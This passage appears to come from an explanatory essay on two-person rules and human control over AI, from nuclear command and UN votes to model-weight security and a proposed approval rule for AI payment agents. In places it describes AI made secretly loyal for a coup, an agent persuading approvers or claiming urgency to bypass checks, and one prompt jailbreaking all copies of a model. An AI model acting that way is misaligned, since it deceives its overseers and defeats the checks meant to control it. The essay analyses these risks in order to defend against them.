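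Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks AI that speeds up decisions and shapes "what commanders believe to be true" may be a more serious danger than AI with authority to launch nuclear weapons (*Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, 2026). A persuasive AI could also mislead someone approving a payment, but that person can call the supplier to check. A commander has only minutes to decide and no equivalent check.

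AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that these fears are exaggerated, because militaries are adopting AI rapidly but not for nuclear decisions, and authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to give up that power. This is a good argument against the fear that a machine will launch nuclear weapons by itself. It is a weaker argument against Shanahan's fear, because AI already supports the work of US nuclear forces. Their head told Congress in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams".

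AI might also improve a president's decision. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* points out that a president with only minutes can hardly weigh the options today, and that a decision aid could estimate the military effects and civilian deaths from each. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that AI could improve how early-warning information is processed, verified and presented. A tool that estimates casualties would be safer than one that recommends a strike, but it still matters which options the tool includes. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive menus of responses generated by algorithms. A president who chooses from such a menu has taken a positive human action, even if the menu left out the best option.

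### The votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) went further than the nuclear powers' promises. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice, and to tell other countries about them as far as national security allows.

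A committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea were among the nine that voted against it, according to the United Nations. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, reports that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

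France and Britain voted no even though the resolution quotes their own promise of human control. Countries may accept a principle but refuse to let others supervise how they apply it. Assembly resolutions are not legally binding, so the main practical effect of this one was to put the subject on the following year's agenda.

The same split appeared on 4 December 2026, when the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons ended their first review conference. They called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems, according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference, so none of the states that made the call has nuclear weapons.

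### Turning the principle into equipment

In November 2026 the journal Arms Control Today published a proposal for closing the gap between principle and practice. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human launch authority will be meaningful only if cooperative security agreements turn the principle into operational safeguards. The association's director, Daryl Kimball, had listed several that July. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, proposed these measures, among others:

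- Governments would build "firebreaks" into command systems, which would block any step leading to nuclear use or escalation unless a human approved it.
- AI that assists early warning would stay physically disconnected from launch authority.
- Militaries would not use AI to select nuclear targets or to revise them during a war.
- Nuclear-armed states would report regularly to a group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command.
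- They would also move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

The physical disconnection is the strongest of these measures against an accidental launch. Like the lock that Rivet Save added to the Minuteman, it works even when people are tired or careless. But it can't stop a false warning from reaching the president through a human messenger. Giving up prompt retaliation would help more with false warnings, because officials would have time to compare them with other evidence, such as whether any missile has landed.

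Verification is difficult because no country will let a rival read the software in its command system, whereas inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images. The reports Kimball proposes would be useful mainly for agreeing on definitions, and other governments would have to take much of their content on trust.

### Two keys for the AI model itself

Some of the most important decisions reserved for humans concern AI models themselves. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of protection, from defence against amateurs to defence against the top operations of the most capable states. The third level is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. The report's controls include requiring more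 than one person to authorise access to the weights.

AI developers have adopted versions of the two-person rule to protect model weights. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that granting access to storage for its research models' weights required approval from several people. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among more than 100 controls. This use fits the rule's original design well, because the threat is a lone insider and an hour's delay does little harm.

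An employee can change what a model does without touching its weights. In May 2025 the Grok chatbot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions and said that somebody had bypassed its existing review process. It promised new checks to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review.

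The decision to release a model is closer to the pilot's authority. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 gives this decision to the company's leadership, advised by an internal safety group. A committee of the board can reverse it. However, everyone involved belongs to the same company, whose revenue depends on releases. The committee can also only reverse a decision in time if it hears about the problem before the release.

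### When nobody is left to refuse

Two-person rules also rely on an older, informal protection. A leader who wants to do something terrible needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament during a coup attempt in Moscow, and the coup collapsed.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group may no longer need anyone else's cooperation. Those who control the systems could make them loyal to one leader, perhaps secretly. The paper recommends rules against AI assistance with coups, audits for hidden loyalties and wider access to the most powerful systems.

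The argument is stronger for coups than for nuclear launches. A coup takes several days and needs thousands of people, many of whom can see what is happening. A launch needs only a few officers for a few minutes, and the Air Force screens out people who seem unlikely to turn their keys. Replacing those officers with software would still remove the possibility that they refuse, although the procedure was never designed to encourage refusal.

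In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic notes that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed "many human hands". It asks Claude to refuse to help with them, so that its refusal can act as a check in the way that people's refusals have. Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist human oversight through deception or sabotage, so Claude may decline to take part in something but may not take control to prevent it.

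Copies of one model will tend to refuse or obey together, unlike soldiers, who have different consciences. A prompt that gets one copy to cooperate will probably work on the others. The developer can also train the model to stop refusing, faster than a general could do the same with an army. The protection from refusals therefore depends on who can change the model, so changes to its training need at least as much two-person control as copying its weights does.

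A model that can refuse orders might refuse a lawful one because it mistakes the order for part of a coup. It would then fail when a legitimate government needed it, which is the "always" side of the always/never dilemma. The risk is smaller when the government also employs people who can do the job without the model.

### A rule for one large payment

None of these texts includes all the conditions that the evidence supports. The following rule tries to include them all for a much smaller problem, an AI agent that proposes a large irreversible payment. It applies when payments to the same recipient total $100,000 or more within 30 days, so that nobody can avoid it by splitting a payment.

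1. The agent holds no credential that can release money. The payment system releases a payment only after two named employees approve it from their own accounts, which neither the agent nor its administrators can create or control.
2. One approver works from the signed contract and the delivery record. The other calls the supplier on a number the company had on file before the agent made its proposal. Both do this before reading the agent's explanation.
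3. Each approver records a decision, with the amount and account number they expect, before learning the other's. If either refuses, the payment stops. They may then discuss it and decide again, but the system keeps the first answers.
4. The system holds every approved payment for one business day. A third employee uses that time to compare the total about to leave the bank with the amount the company owes.
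5. The agent may propose ten such payments a day. After three refusals in a day, the company suspends the agent until somebody outside the team that runs it has investigated.
6. Each approver also receives about one planted bad order a day, which the system can never pay. The company scores approvers individually, on bad orders missed and good orders refused, and tells them the result immediately. Their pay does not depend on how many payments they approve.
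7. Either approver may stop a payment or suspend the agent at any time. No emergency allows anyone to release a payment early or with fewer approvals.

The first clause matters most because, like the lock in Rivet Save, it does not depend on anyone paying attention. Excluding accounts that the agent's administrators control stops one person from acting as both approvers.

The second clause deals with persuasion. In the earlier payment example, giving one of two checkers separate evidence greatly reduced the share of bad orders that both approved. The order matters too, since Recchia and colleagues found that researching an AI system's answer after reading it can make people more confident in the answer when it is wrong.

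The third clause is based on Horten's bribery game, in which officials who could chat first were more likely to accept a bribe together. It also guards against the primed checks that were common in the Sydney hospital, and writing down the expected amount would have exposed Citibank's error. However, two people who know different things may both miss something they would have worked out together. They can still talk after a refusal, but if they approve by mistake, they will have had no chance to talk first.

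The fourth clause, like the minimum delay on Minuteman launch commands, allows time to notice a mistake. The length of the company's delay, one business day, is based on judgement, not an experiment. The delay helps only if somebody examines payments while they are still pending, because a later check, such as Citibank's reconciliation, comes too late to stop them.

The fifth clause limits both repeated attempts and the approval fatigue that Anthropic saw in its testers. Suppose the two approvers together approve 2% of bad orders, and the agent proposes only bad orders. With ten independent attempts, it has an 18% chance of getting at least one approved. Suspending it after three refusals reduces this to 6%. If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of good orders, an honest agent that makes ten proposals a day would be suspended about once every three weeks, which a company can tolerate.

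Cymek's experiments support the individual scores in the sixth clause, but measuring them is slow. At one planted order a day, an approver would need more than a year to catch the roughly 300 in a row that rule out a miss rate above 1%. A company with ten approvers could pool their results and estimate their average miss rate within about six weeks.

The last clause lets either approver stop a payment but requires both to release one, which follows from Sah and Stiglitz's model. Unlike a pilot, the approvers do not need emergency power to proceed, because a payment can usually wait. Similarly, the Air Force's emergency exceptions do not let anyone use a nuclear weapon without a valid order.

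The clauses could also weaken one another. Approvers may check a payment less carefully if they know a third employee will look at it the next day. Sagan warned of the same problem with guards. The planted orders should show whether this happens, provided the company scores the approvers before the third employee sees the payment.

### Cost, delay and faster rivals

The most common objection to such rules is cost. If two approvers each spend 20 minutes on a payment, ten payments a day take 400 minutes. At $60 an hour, that is $400 a day, or $40 per payment, which is 0.04% of the smallest payment the rule covers. The planted orders and the third employee might double that cost. The rule has a threshold because these checks would cost too much for small purchases such as office supplies. Below the threshold, the company could rely on automatic limits and later audits.

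Delaying most large payments costs little. At 5% interest, holding $400,000 for a day costs about $55, and the company can start the process a day earlier if it knows when the money is due. But some payments can't wait, such as a deposit that a clearing house demands within the hour. The company should handle these under its ordinary dual control instead of the agent's process, and only if the agent neither prepared nor recommended them. Otherwise an agent could avoid the rule by persuading an employee that a payment was urgent.

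Knight Capital could not have operated under this rule, because a broker that trades so quickly has to rely on software reviews and automatic limits instead.

The hardest problem is competition from rivals who move faster. A competitor that lets its agent release large payments on its own gains only a small advantage, because it completes a few transactions a day sooner. Two-party access to model weights also causes little delay. Requiring people to review every important experiment that AI agents run could slow a developer much more, and a company that expects its competitors to skip the review has a strong reason to skip it too. A law can remove this disadvantage among companies in one country, but not against companies abroad.

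A nuclear-armed government may fear that waiting for a careful human judgement would let an enemy destroy its missiles first. Countries with submarines at sea have less reason to fear this, because a force likely to survive an attack does not have to launch within minutes. A country whose weapons are few and easy to find lacks this protection, and AI that tracks submarines better would weaken it for every country that has it.

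Such countries would need agreements with their rivals. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that cooperation may be easier where AI and nuclear policy overlap than in other areas of either field. The US–China statement supports this optimism, but the votes on resolution 80/23 count against it. In a modest first agreement, each side could commit to keeping early-warning AI disconnected from launch systems. This would not slow either side down, since a human already has to pass on the order.
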